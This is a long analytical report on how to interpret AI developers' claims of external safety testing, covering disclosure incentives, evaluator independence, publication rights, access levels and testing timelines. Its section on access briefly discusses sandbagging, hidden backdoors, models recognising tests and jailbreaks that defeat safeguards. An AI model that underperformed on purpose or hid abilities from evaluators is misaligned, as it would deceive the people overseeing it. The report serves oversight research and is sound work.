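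The same reasoning applies to testing claims. Four hypothetical companies each say, truthfully, that outside experts found nothing. Their tests catch 80%, 60%, 40% and 20% of dangerous models, and each model again has a 20% prior chance of being dangerous. If no company describes its test, readers give all four models the same 11.1% chance of being dangerous. The company with the best test can lower that estimate for its own model by describing the test. Readers then know that the remaining tests are weaker on average, which gives the company with the next-best test a reason to describe its own.

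| Companies still silent, by the share of cases their tests catch | Estimate for each silent company's model | Estimate for the company with the best remaining test, if it discloses |
|---|---|---|
| 80%, 60%, 40%, 20% | 11.1% | 4.8% |
| 60%, 40%, 20% | 13.0% | 9.1% |
| 40%, 20% | 14.9% | 13.0% |
| 20% | 16.7% | 16.7% |

Only the company with the weakest test has nothing to gain from disclosure, so a sceptical reader can infer that a silent company used that test. On this argument, the right estimate after a "nothing found" claim that doesn't describe the test is 16.7%, not 11.1%. Grossman shows that the conclusion holds even for a monopolist, because the pressure to disclose comes from buyers' suspicion rather than from competition.

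### Where the argument fails

Unravelling happens only if a company's disclosures are true and readers can verify them with almost no effort or expense. Grossman contrasts a diamond's weight, which anyone can check, with a doctor's claim to be "the best ulcer doctor in the world", which is too vague to verify. A claim of "rigorous external testing" is more like the doctor's. Even a detailed account may be hard for outsiders to check if only the company and its evaluator hold the records.

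Silence identifies the worst company only if disclosure is also free. In *Random Disclosure Costs*, Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026) define the equilibrium with costs as the point where readers value a silent company at the average value of the companies that choose silence. Suppose, for illustration, that quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100 and disclosure costs every company 10 points. Companies below 20 then stay silent, and readers value them at 10, their average. A company at 19 would be worth only 9 after disclosing, so it stays silent and is valued at 10. Silence still lowers readers' estimate of a company in this example, but it doesn't show that the company is the worst.

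Disclosure costs also differ between companies, and readers can't observe them. A company may have to negotiate with its evaluator, have lawyers review the text or remove details that could help an attacker. Bertomeu and colleagues used managers' earnings forecasts to estimate a model with such hidden costs, and found that the costs were high on average and varied widely. Many of the forecasts contained bad news, which a model with one fixed cost can't explain. Bertomeu and colleagues also show that costs don't always prevent unravelling. If the worst cases are bad enough, they lower the value of every silent company, and even companies with fairly poor results prefer to disclose.

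Readers also have to know that the company has something to disclose. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a seller whose tests are occasionally inconclusive. Buyers can't tell whether a silent seller found a fault or got no clear result, so a seller of poor goods can pass for one whose test was inconclusive. A confidentiality agreement that binds the evaluator lets a company hide a weak test in the same way. If the agreement also binds the company, it can't give details of the test, whether strong or weak.

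Finally, readers must notice the omission and draw the sceptical conclusion. Milgrom's proof in effect assumes that the buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". A reader who has never seen the seven disclosure items listed may not realise that a claim omits any of them.

### Do people discount silence enough?

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports laboratory experiments in which one player received private information and decided whether to disclose it to another. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended on how they expected receivers to react, and their expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what senders withheld unless they got repeated feedback.

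Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann (2021), in *Spin Doctors*, built on that design to compare silence with vagueness. A sender received a whole number from 0 to 5, each equally likely, and wanted the receiver to guess as high as possible. In one version, senders could reveal the exact number or say nothing. In the other, they could also give any range that contained it. The experiment ran for 15 rounds.

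In the model behind the experiment, a sophisticated receiver assumes the number is the lowest in the stated range, while a naive one assumes it is the average. If a sender with a 2 says "between 2 and 5", the sophisticated receiver guesses 2 and the naive one guesses 3.5. The reader who settled on 11.1% in the worked example reasoned like the naive receiver, treating the possible tests as equally likely without asking why the company hadn't said which one was used.

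In the model, naive receivers also give senders with low numbers a reason to stay silent. When senders can give only exact numbers, only a sender with a 0 stays silent if fewer than a quarter of receivers are naive, but senders with a 0, 1 or 2 all stay silent if more than three-quarters are. In the latter case, the silent senders' numbers average 1, but naive receivers guess 2.5.

The participants behaved much as the model predicted. The most common vague message was close to the one that would mislead naive receivers most, and receivers fell into naive and sophisticated groups. Naive receivers made smaller mistakes when senders had to be exact, even though senders then disclosed less often. The overall gain in accuracy was not statistically significant across all senders, because a few mistakenly hid a 5. It was significant among senders who acted in their own interest, who are probably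 the best comparison for companies.

A claim can also give one detail and omit another, for example by naming METR without describing its access. *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* reports an experiment that increased the number of attributes a sender could disclose from one to two. Senders then disclosed more unfavourable information because they expected receivers to be suspicious if they disclosed only one attribute, but receivers did not become more suspicious. A reader may likewise give a company credit for naming its evaluator without asking why it didn't describe the evaluator's access.

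People can trust too little as well as too much. In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026), participants could delegate decisions, such as whether a hotel review was fake, to one of ten AI systems of varying quality. With no information about quality, they used AI too little when poor systems were rare and too much when they were common. Showing them each system's accuracy but not a second quality score helped them avoid the poor systems, but less when most systems were poor. The researchers chose which scores to show, whereas a developer could show only the flattering one, so the benefit of partial disclosure may not carry over to system cards.

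These experiments used simple, artificial tasks. Specialists who read system cards for a living may be more sceptical than laboratory participants, and they can warn other readers. But participants in the two earlier studies became more sceptical with feedback. Readers of system cards rarely get feedback on whether they were too trusting, because a company that withholds an outside result seldom reveals it later.

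### When an omission is a bad sign

The more likely a company would have been to leave out the same information when the news was good, the less the omission should count against it. Suppose a company says that outsiders tested its model for a dangerous capability but doesn't give the result. The prior probability that the model has the capability is still 20%, and the test detects it in 80% of the models that have it. Some companies never publish outside results. The rest publish them only when the test finds nothing.

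| Share of companies that never publish results | Chance that the model is dangerous, given that the company withheld the result |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 10% | 67.2% |
| 50% | 31.0% |
| 90% | 21.4% |
| 100% | 20% |

If the share is 50%, for example, a company withholds the result in 90% of cases where the model is dangerous and 50% of cases where it is not. The probability that the model is dangerous when the result is withheld is then 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.40), or 31.0%. The same omission can therefore be strong evidence of danger or uninformative, depending on companies' habits. It can even be mildly reassuring, as in the earlier example, if companies tend not to mention testing at all after a bad result.

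A missing result is often the most suspicious omission, because a clean result is good publicity and takes one sentence to report. Google reported outside findings for Gemini 3 Pro, and Anthropic reported that METR's findings were consistent with its own. xAI gave no findings in its passage on Grok 4.20. This omission counts somewhat against the model, but xAI generally discloses so little about outside testing that it might well have left out a clean result too.

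Missing details about access, time and control of publication are weaker evidence against any one company. All five claims in the September 2026 count left them out, including OpenAI's account of Gray Swan's work, which reported a large improvement. Anthropic's summary did not describe METR's access, though a later section of the same card did. When companies routinely omit a fact, its absence is weak evidence about the test. A missing name is also hard to interpret, because a company may withhold it for reasons unrelated to the result.

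Readers can learn more from a company's break with its own habits than from an omission it always makes. For example, readers who knew that UK AISI had tested Mythos 5 had reason to ask why there were no results for Mythos 5.1, which the institute did not get before release. The missing test alone is not evidence that Mythos 5.1 was more dangerous.

Legal duties can make an omission more informative in the same way. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to summarise how third-party evaluators were involved, so a card that omits the subject suggests a failure to comply. In 2025, the same omission could have been ordinary practice. But a card that includes only the phrase "external experts took part" is still compatible with a strong test, a weak one or a bad result, so a reader who started at 20% has little reason to lower that estimate.

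## Does it matter who the evaluator is, who chose them and who pays?

A reader who knows an evaluator's name can look up its earlier work, check its ties to the developer and ask it whether the developer's account is right. But the name may help with only some of these checks. A well-known evaluator can be competent but financially tied to the developer, and one without such ties may have signed an agreement that stops it from answering questions.

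### A name does not establish independence

The Future of Life Institute lists nine outside evaluators that tested GPT-5 for OpenAI. One was Microsoft's AI Red Team, which covered frontier harms, content safety and psychosocial harms. Microsoft was also one of OpenAI's largest investors and sold products built on OpenAI's models.

Microsoft had good reasons to look hard for faults, since any it missed could have ended up in its own products. It had less reason to publicise them, because bad news about GPT-5 could have hurt its investment and sales. This financial tie doesn't show that the tests were poor, but a claim that "external experts" had tested GPT-5 for content safety would have been true without disclosing it.

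In the previous section's worked examples, evaluators reported everything they found. With a 20% prior that a model is dangerous and a test that catches 80% of dangerous models, a clean report lowered the reader's estimate to 4.8%. If the evaluator gives clean reports to half of the dangerous models it catches, 60% of all dangerous models get one, and the estimate falls only to 13.0%. A clean report from an honest evaluator whose test caught only 40% of dangerous models would be equally strong evidence.

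Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. This standard is stricter than only requiring evaluators to be outside the company, and Microsoft would not have met it as an evaluator of GPT-5.

Goodfire's ties to OpenAI are harder to classify. Goodfire studies the internal workings of models and is one of the four organisations that OpenAI chose for its embedded assessments in November 2026. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal could be a sign of independence, but Goodfire might still sell to OpenAI later, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms. OpenAI also says Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement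 looks a lot like contract work.

Apollo Research had done joint research with OpenAI before its pilot there, including work on training models not to scheme. That history makes Apollo better qualified to assess OpenAI's methods, but Apollo may also have to judge techniques it helped to test. Readers can weigh this because Apollo describes the earlier work in its announcement.

An evaluator that is independent of the developer can still face pressure from someone else. *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by PBS News, covers the US government's testing centre, which it calls the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, although the centre is an independent division of the Commerce Department. The request raises a concern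 about political influence, but it doesn't show that anyone altered a test result. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has supported much of the research on catastrophic risks from AI. Readers may disagree about whether those ties are a conflict of interest, but they can't judge if they don't know who did the testing.

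### How Gujarat changed its pollution auditors' incentives

The strongest evidence on selection and payment comes from *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a field experiment conducted with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Heavily polluting plants there must have an outside auditor measure their emissions each year. Under the existing system, each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

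The system already had safeguards on paper. The regulator certified the auditors and could decertify any that filed false reports. An audit firm could work for the same plant for no more than three years in a row. The audit reports went to the regulator as well as the plant, so officials knew which firm had produced each one.

Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, well below the estimated cost of taking all the measurements. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees. These low prices suggested that some auditors weren't taking all the readings they reported.

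The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat over two years. The researchers randomly picked about half of them for a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the average cost of the work.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning the plant.
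- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to the repeat readings earned more. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made unannounced checks at plants that had stayed under the old system, so the researchers could compare what auditors reported with what the colleges measured at the same plants. The first three rows of the table come from the published regression estimates and cover air and water pollutants together. The last two cover only suspended particles, such as soot and dust from boilers.

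| Measure | Plant chose and paid its auditor | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Readings within the legal limit, according to the repeat checks | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Gap | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |
| Particle readings just under the limit (75% to 100% of it), according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings just under the limit, according to the repeat checks | 19% | 14% |

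Under the old system, auditors therefore reported at least 65% of over-limit readings as within the limit. Under the new system, they did so for at least 14%. False reports tended to fall just under the limit, which made a plant look compliant but not suspiciously clean. Some misreporting continued under the new system, since auditors still reported far more particle readings in that range than the repeat checks found.

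Some auditing firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new one. Changing the terms of the job was enough to change what these firms reported, so the improvement did not come simply from better auditors joining the new system.

Plants in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants. The fall came mainly from water pollution at the dirtiest plants, and the change in air pollution was not statistically significant. The average also depends partly on a few plants with very high readings. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the reduction shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, though they had reason to think those readings were genuine. The share of readings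 within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each contributed. They suspect that some would fail alone. For example, if a plant can still choose its auditor, a reputation for leniency remains valuable even when someone checks the auditor's work. Separate but weaker evidence suggests that the bonuses had an effect. The pollution levels that auditors reported under the new system jumped at the start of the second year, when the bonuses began.

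### What this suggests for AI evaluators

The Gujarat audits are good evidence that outside auditors can misreport on a large scale when the company they inspect chooses and pays them, but they don't show that AI evaluators do the same. Several of the best-known AI evaluators are non-profits that publish under their own names and whose reputations depend on finding problems. Pollution readings also have a legal limit, which gives auditors an obvious number to aim for, and many AI evaluations have no equivalent.

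Payment may be less of a problem in AI than in Gujarat. OpenAI said in November 2025 that it offered all its outside assessors compensation, as money or as credits for using its models, and that payment never depended on the results. Some assessors decline it. But an evaluator that wants another contract has the same incentive as the auditors in Gujarat, who knew that plants might not rehire them after a bad result, even if their fee didn't depend on it.

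Refusing payment removes only part of an evaluator's incentive to please the company it tests. Transluce is taking no money from OpenAI for its six-week pilot, although OpenAI is covering the computing costs and providing devices and workspace. OpenAI must also approve the participating Transluce staff and decides whether to grant any further access they request. The two organisations plan a fuller assessment in early 2027 but haven't settled the details. A bad relationship with OpenAI could therefore put Transluce's access and the later assessment at risk. Transluce has promised to report which requests OpenAI refused, so readers should be able to see at least some of the effects of this dependence.

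The developer's power to choose the evaluator is the closest parallel with the old system in Gujarat. Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's embedded programme assigns evaluators at random, and a government institute also needs the developer's cooperation to test a model before release. A practical reason for not assigning evaluators at random is that few organisations can test an advanced model for a particular danger, whereas Gujarat had dozens of certified firms that could all take the same measurements. Random assignment among three qualified evaluators would be possible but would do little good if two lacked the staff.

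Repeat checks may be easier to introduce than random assignment. A second evaluator could rerun a random sample of the first one's tests on the same checkpoint, without the first knowing in advance which ones. This would help catch careless or dishonest work, but not a weakness both evaluators shared, such as a poor method for drawing out the model's abilities.

Brundage and colleagues recommend mandatory disclosure of financial relationships, standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors, and for a body that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Several of these researchers work for evaluators that the rules would bind. OpenAI's November 2026 announcement includes protocols for conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

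Someone also has to act on honest reports. Plants in Gujarat had reason to clean up because the regulator imposed heavy penalties. About 10% of the plants in the study had lost their electricity or water connection at least once in the year before the study began. An AI developer that receives a bad report may fix the problem, as OpenAI did when SecureBio found that a version of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused certain requests. In many cases, though, the developer alone decides what to do.

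### Does naming individual auditors improve their work?

Evidence from financial auditing is mixed on whether naming people improves their work. Britain and the United States both introduced rules that identify the partner in charge of an audit, but the audited company still pays the audit firm. These rules are therefore a better test of naming than Gujarat is.

For financial years beginning from April 2008, Britain has required the lead auditor to sign the audit report in their own name as well as the firm's. *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Audit Partner Signature* (Carcello and Li, 2013) compared audits before and after the change. Afterwards, companies' accounts showed fewer signs of manipulated earnings, auditors issued more qualified opinions (which state a reservation about the accounts), and audit fees rose. These results are consistent with lead auditors taking more care once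 their names were on the report, but the rule took effect during the financial crisis, when auditors had other reasons to be cautious.

Since 2017, American audit firms have had to name the lead partner on Form AP, which they file with the audit regulator for a public database. *What's in a Name?* (Cunningham, Li and colleagues, 2019) compared changes at the affected companies with changes in several comparison groups and did not find a reliable improvement in audit quality. The study had to infer quality from the companies' accounts and similar evidence, because nobody can observe it directly. Naming partners may have added little pressure because they already faced inspections and lawsuits. A name on a separate form may also matter less to a partner than a signature on the report itself.

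The audit firm's name was already public before both rules took effect, whereas many AI testing claims don't name the organisation that did the testing. The studies therefore provide evidence on whether it helps to name a person within a known firm, but little on the benefit of naming the organisation when readers didn't already know it. If anything, the American result suggests that little would be lost if developers kept individual testers' names private, provided they named the organisation.

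### Who controls what the evaluator can publish?

Naming an evaluator is less useful if the evaluator can't speak publicly. The Future of Life Institute collected the terms that five developers offered in 2025, mostly from the developers' survey replies.

| Developer and model | Could evaluators publish their own account? | Who wrote the developer's account? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | With OpenAI's approval for work done before release; freely for independent work on the released model | OpenAI summarised the findings and had the final say on the system card |
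| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | After company review and possible redaction | Anthropic summarised the findings |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Not specified | Google DeepMind's staff rated the severity of the findings and wrote the reports |
| xAI, Grok 4 | After company review or possible redaction | Not specified |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | Without company approval, once the model was out | Not specified |

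OpenAI showed its summary to the evaluator before release to confirm it was factually accurate. This should catch plain errors, but it gives the evaluator less power over emphasis, such as whether a worrying result appears in the first paragraph or the last.

Google DeepMind kept more of the judgement for itself. Its outside testers chose their own methods and handed over their analyses, raw data and materials. The company's experts then used its own safety frameworks to decide how harmful the model's outputs were. One advantage of this approach is that a single team can apply the same scale to the work of many testers. But the final report could describe an answer as a minor problem even if the tester considered it dangerous.

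Z.ai's terms were the most generous on paper, but its evaluator was a body under a Chinese government ministry. Such a body might not be free to publish what it likes, even with the company's permission.

All of OpenAI's outside assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI has published excerpts from its contracts with them. One excerpt requires the assessor to get written approval before publishing research based on the work. Confidential information includes the outputs of any model, version or snapshot that OpenAI has not released to the public by the planned publication date. An assessor who tested only an early checkpoint could therefore still be bound after the launch, because the public never receives that checkpoint.

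Another excerpt treats the terms of the agreement as confidential too. An assessor bound by that clause might need OpenAI's permission to tell a journalist whether OpenAI could have blocked publication. The excerpts are illustrative and come from more than one agreement, so they may not all apply to every assessor. Under one of them, most confidentiality obligations end after two years, except those covering trade secrets.

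OpenAI says it reviews publications to protect confidential information and check facts. METR, Apollo Research and Irregular have all published reports after such a review, so requiring approval doesn't prevent all publication. But readers can't see reports that OpenAI didn't approve, or those that evaluators never wrote because they expected a refusal. Brundage and colleagues think companies should get a structured chance to correct factual errors without gaining undue influence over the conclusions, but a general right of approval doesn't separate correction from influence.

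The terms of the November 2026 pilots are better in this respect. Transluce has editorial control of its report. OpenAI can read it in advance and ask for cuts to protect intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce can tell the public if the cuts meaningfully affected its conclusions. Apollo Research's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, are similar and bar OpenAI from requesting redactions "simply because a finding is unfavorable". Apollo calls the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work "meta-transparency".

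That right helps readers even when the evidence stays secret. Suppose an evaluator concludes that a safeguard is weak, and the developer removes the evidence that proves it. Under the older contract terms, readers might see neither that evidence nor any sign that it existed. With the newer rights, the evaluator could publish the conclusion, say that the developer removed some of the evidence and explain how much this matters.

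Transluce still can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If it found a serious fault in one of them, its complete findings would go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board but not to the public. The committee can also hear disputes about redactions. Transluce describes the committee as independent, but it is part of OpenAI's governance.

OpenAI also has some control over what evaluators can report from conversations with its staff. Apollo can't publish information from those conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it by other means, though Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. According to NPR, if an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them. This may discourage employees from reporting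 problems. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, and that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations.

In October 2026, Anthropic announced that METR, which had begun to receive employee-like access, would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic had been able to edit METR's earlier contributions to its system cards. A report that METR publishes itself would let readers compare METR's findings with Anthropic's summary.

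### Reasons to withhold a name

Developers have legitimate reasons to keep some testers anonymous, and the strongest is probably personal safety. A virologist who tests whether a model can help make a biological weapon might be harassed, or approached by people who want the same information. Contractors whose job is to break through safeguards may also prefer to keep that work private.

This argument is about protecting people, so a report can usually still name their organisation. SecureBio can put its name to a report on biological risks without saying which employee wrote which prompt. But naming the organisation doesn't protect people at a firm of two or three, or an expert who works alone. In those cases, a developer could describe the expert's qualifications and say that it withheld the name for safety. Readers still couldn't contact the expert, but they would know why the name was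 missing.

Commercial confidentiality is a weaker reason to withhold an evaluator's name once the model is public. Before launch, news that a biosecurity firm has started work for a developer might reveal that a new model is coming. After launch, the evaluator may still want to keep its client list private, and the developer may not want competitors to know which specialists it uses. But Google DeepMind named three evaluators in its 2026 survey reply, so it evidently didn't think their names had to stay secret.

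Governments have stronger grounds for secrecy, particularly when a test draws on classified knowledge of weapons or cyberattacks. But usually the content of the test is sensitive, not the fact that a government body ran it. For example, UK AISI published its results on the two Astra models under its own name. If an intelligence agency wanted to keep its involvement secret, a developer could refer to "a government agency that we cannot name". The claim would still be unattributed, but it would be more informative than "external experts".

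Anonymity might also protect evaluators from lobbying. If investors, competitors, campaigners or politicians knew who was about to report on a model, they could press that evaluator for the conclusion they wanted. The attacks Curi describes show that evaluators can become political targets. Developers could reduce the pressure by waiting until the model's release to name the evaluator. This would give less protection to an evaluator that tests every new model, because people would soon guess that it was working on the next one.

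Withholding an evaluator's name does not protect it from the developer, which always knows who the evaluator is. An unnamed evaluator may be easier for the developer to influence, since nobody outside can ask whether it agrees with the published summary. In Gujarat, the plants that wanted favourable reports were the auditors' clients.

Developers could also let evaluators decide whether to disclose their involvement. A contract could allow them to say that they tested a model, and under what terms, even if their findings remained confidential. Evaluators with good reason to stay anonymous could do so, and others could correct misleading claims about their work. OpenAI's 2025 contract excerpts make the terms of the agreement confidential, so an evaluator bound by them would need an exception. Apollo's right to explain the conditions of its work shows that OpenAI is willing to grant one.

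## How do access, time and model version change a result?

Even an independent evaluator that can publish freely can report only on what the developer let it test. Suppose two such evaluators each write "no concern found". One spent three days sending questions to a model with its safety filters on, and the other spent a month examining the model's internals. The second evaluator's statement is much better evidence that the model lacks a dangerous ability.

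*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three parts that can differ between evaluations: what evaluators can do with the model, what the company tells them about it, and how much time they get.

### Model access, information and time

In this scheme, black-box access can go well beyond what a paying customer gets. Evaluators may be able to switch off the safety filters, use a helpful-only model or read the raw chain of thought. Grey-box access also lets them fine-tune the model (train it further on data they choose). White-box access adds full use of the model's activations (the values it computes while producing an answer) and gradients (which show how small changes inside the model would alter its output).

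Deeper access can change the result of the same test. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to a certain request one time in 1,000. An evaluator who sends the request 100 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing that answer (0.999¹⁰⁰), and would need about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. An evaluator with grey-box access may be able to read log-probabilities, which show how likely the model is to produce each possible next piece of text. These let the evaluator calculate how likely a particular dangerous answer is without waiting for it to appear, but only for answers the evaluator thinks to check.

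A company can share information with evaluators about the training data, the set-up in which the model will run, its own test results and the safeguards. For example, an evaluator who has the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) can better judge whether the model failed to answer because it lacked the knowledge or because the instructions forbade an answer.

Access, information and time can only partly make up for one another. An evaluator who is short of time can use log-probabilities to get a precise estimate from fewer samples. But Charnock and colleagues point out that a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour, is very hard to find with black-box access, even if the evaluator has all the training data. Extra information also helps little if the evaluator has no time to read it.

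### Three access levels

Charnock and colleagues combine the three parts into access levels AL1 to AL3, each including everything in the level below. The last two columns of the table show what a clean result would mean at each level.

| Level | Model access | Information | What a clean result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including a helpful-only model, the chain of thought and the option to turn filters off | System prompt, topics left out of the training data, how well the filters perform, and the company's assertions about its own tests | The methods tried brought out no obvious danger | Rare answers, and abilities that appear only after further training |
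| AL2 | Grey-box, including fine-tuning, log-probabilities and the filters' responses | A detailed description of the company's test methods and the settings used to run the model | Fine-tuning did not bring out the ability either | Whether the model hides something that only its internals would show |
| AL3 | White-box | Full internal test reports and transcripts, and a detailed breakdown of the training data | The ability is probably absent, not just hidden | Errors in the tools for reading internals, and changes made after the test |

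Charnock and colleagues also use the levels to interpret the EU's Code of Practice, which requires "appropriate" access without saying concretely what that is. They read AL1 as the minimum that companies signing the Code must provide, AL2 as the state of the art and AL3 as more experimental. They acknowledge that the Code is open to interpretation and that they know only about arrangements that companies or evaluators have made public.

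In January 2026 they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model, one whose weights the company keeps private. That may be changing, since OpenAI's November announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes, says that Goodfire will analyse model internals as part of its embedded assessment. The quoted passage doesn't specify how much of the internals Goodfire can use.

A company can also mix access levels, for example by allowing fine-tuning while sharing little information. A reader would therefore learn more from "AL2 access" than from "external testing", but less than from a list of the access and information the evaluator had.

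### The same clean result in three settings

Suppose an evaluator asks a model 100 questions about growing a dangerous virus and gets no useful answer. If the filters were on, there are at least three possible explanations: the model may not know the answers, it may know them and refuse, or a filter may have blocked the exchange. The result is evidence that the safeguards hold against those 100 questions, but very weak evidence about what the model knows. Someone who finds a new jailbreak may get a different result.

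Suppose the evaluator used a helpful-only model with the filters off, and the model tried to answer but got the virology wrong. This is much better evidence that the model lacks the knowledge, and if the knowledge is missing, a jailbreak would help an attacker little. But the test doesn't show how well the safeguards work. The model might also have done better with more skilful prompting, or it might have answered badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

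An evaluator who also had access to the model's internals could fine-tune the model on virology to see whether the ability emerged, and look in the internals for signs that the model had recognised the test. If neither turned up anything, sandbagging would be a less likely explanation but still a possible one, because the tools for reading a model's internals can miss things.

Anthropic built Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 from the same model but gave Mythos 5.1 looser safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. An evaluator could therefore truthfully report that Fable 5.1 gave no help with a task that Mythos 5.1 would complete. A reader who knew only that "the model" had passed would not know which one the evaluator had tested.

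Outsiders who get no access before release can test only the product that customers use. Its safeguards can hide the model's real abilities, and query limits can leave too little data for a reliable estimate. UK AISI got no pre-release access to Mythos 5.1, although IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* relays a Financial Times report that similar American organisations did. Later in September, Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) reported that the institute would not get new models from either company. The lack of access seems to have been temporary, since UK AISI had published results on GPT-6.2 Astra by early December.

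### Which version did the evaluator test?

Developers keep changing a model until shortly before release, so an evaluator often starts work on a checkpoint that the public will never use. METR describes this happening with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model from November 2025. METR received an early checkpoint on 4 November and a second on 7 November. On 11 November it learned that the second would be the final version. The next day it learned that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and that METR should ideally rerun its evaluations.

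METR describes its evaluation as taking two weeks, but it collected the reported results after the bug notice, except for those it labels as coming from an early checkpoint. This left at most a week to produce the main results before publication on 19 November, and only two days before METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November. Without the dated timeline, readers would assume that the main results came from two weeks of testing.

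Some of METR's supporting evidence still came from the early checkpoint, including 11 of the 31 transcripts in which it read the model's reasoning on AI research tasks. This is a reasonable use of early work, and readers can allow for it because METR disclosed it.

Even a small chance that a model gained a dangerous ability after testing can double a reader's estimate of danger. In the earlier worked example, a clean result from a test that catches 80% of dangerous models lowered that estimate from 20% to 4.8%, assuming the evaluator tested the released model. Suppose instead that the evaluator tested an earlier checkpoint, and that later training had a 5% chance of giving a harmless model the dangerous ability. If a model that already had the ability keeps it, the estimate for the released version is 4.8% plus 5% of the remaining 95.2%, or about 9.5%.

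Developers can reduce this uncertainty by explaining what changed between versions. If the only evidence is the developer's own, as with Gemini 3 Pro, readers have to rely on the company's judgement that an outside finding about one version applies to the next.

Giving evaluators more time can mean that the model they test differs more from the released one, because a checkpoint four weeks old at launch may have diverged further than one a week old. A sensible compromise is to start with an early checkpoint and repeat the most important tests on the final one. SecureBio did something close to this with GPT-6.2 Astra when it received updated versions partway through its work.

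Testing the exact final checkpoint isn't enough. UK AISI suggests testing again after release when a developer adds tools such as web search, increases the amount of text the model can handle or lets customers fine-tune it, and when outsiders find new ways to draw out its abilities. Apollo Research wants outside testing to start earlier in development. It also says some risks depend on the company's procedures as well as the model, such as whether its monitors cover every internal use, which no test of a checkpoint would show.

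### How long evaluators have had

The Code of Practice has a guideline of at least 20 business days. According to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard similarly says that substantially new systems often need at least that long.

That compilation is the most convenient list of testing windows, but an AI model drafted it. miclchen spot-checked it and made corrections, but tells readers to consult the original documents. Its entry for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max matches METR's own timeline. Its entry for Claude Sonnet 4.5 quotes a sentence that appears in Charnock and colleagues' first footnote, but credits it to "Stein et al." The table's figures for GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 come only from quotations in the compilation. The last column compares each window with 20 business days.

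| Model and release date | Evaluator | Documented window | Source | Share of 20 business days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks | miclchen, quoting METR | About 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI and Apollo Research | Less than a week | Charnock and colleagues | Under 25% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | METR | About 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | Three working days | miclchen, quoting the system card | 15% |
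| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 2 to 9 April | miclchen, quoting the system card | About 30% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | METR | Ten business days | METR's text in the system card | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | SecureBio | 26 October to 13 November | SecureBio's report | About 75% |

None of the seven reaches 20 business days, and Charnock and colleagues knew of no company that had given outsiders more than that. In 2025, xAI reported an apparent exception, access of more than five weeks, but outsiders can't easily confirm it because xAI did not name the testers.

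The Code allows exceptions, so the table doesn't show that companies broke it. The seven are also not a fair sample, because many developers disclose no duration, as the low scores for access in published evaluation reports suggest.

The length of an access window also doesn't show how much work the testers did. The compilation quotes the GPT-5 system card as saying that more than 70 experts from Microsoft's AI Red Team took part in its testing over several weeks, which could amount to far more work than a small team could do in a month. A tester may not use the whole window, so when a system card gives only the date an evaluator received access, the time from then to launch is an upper limit on how long the testing took.

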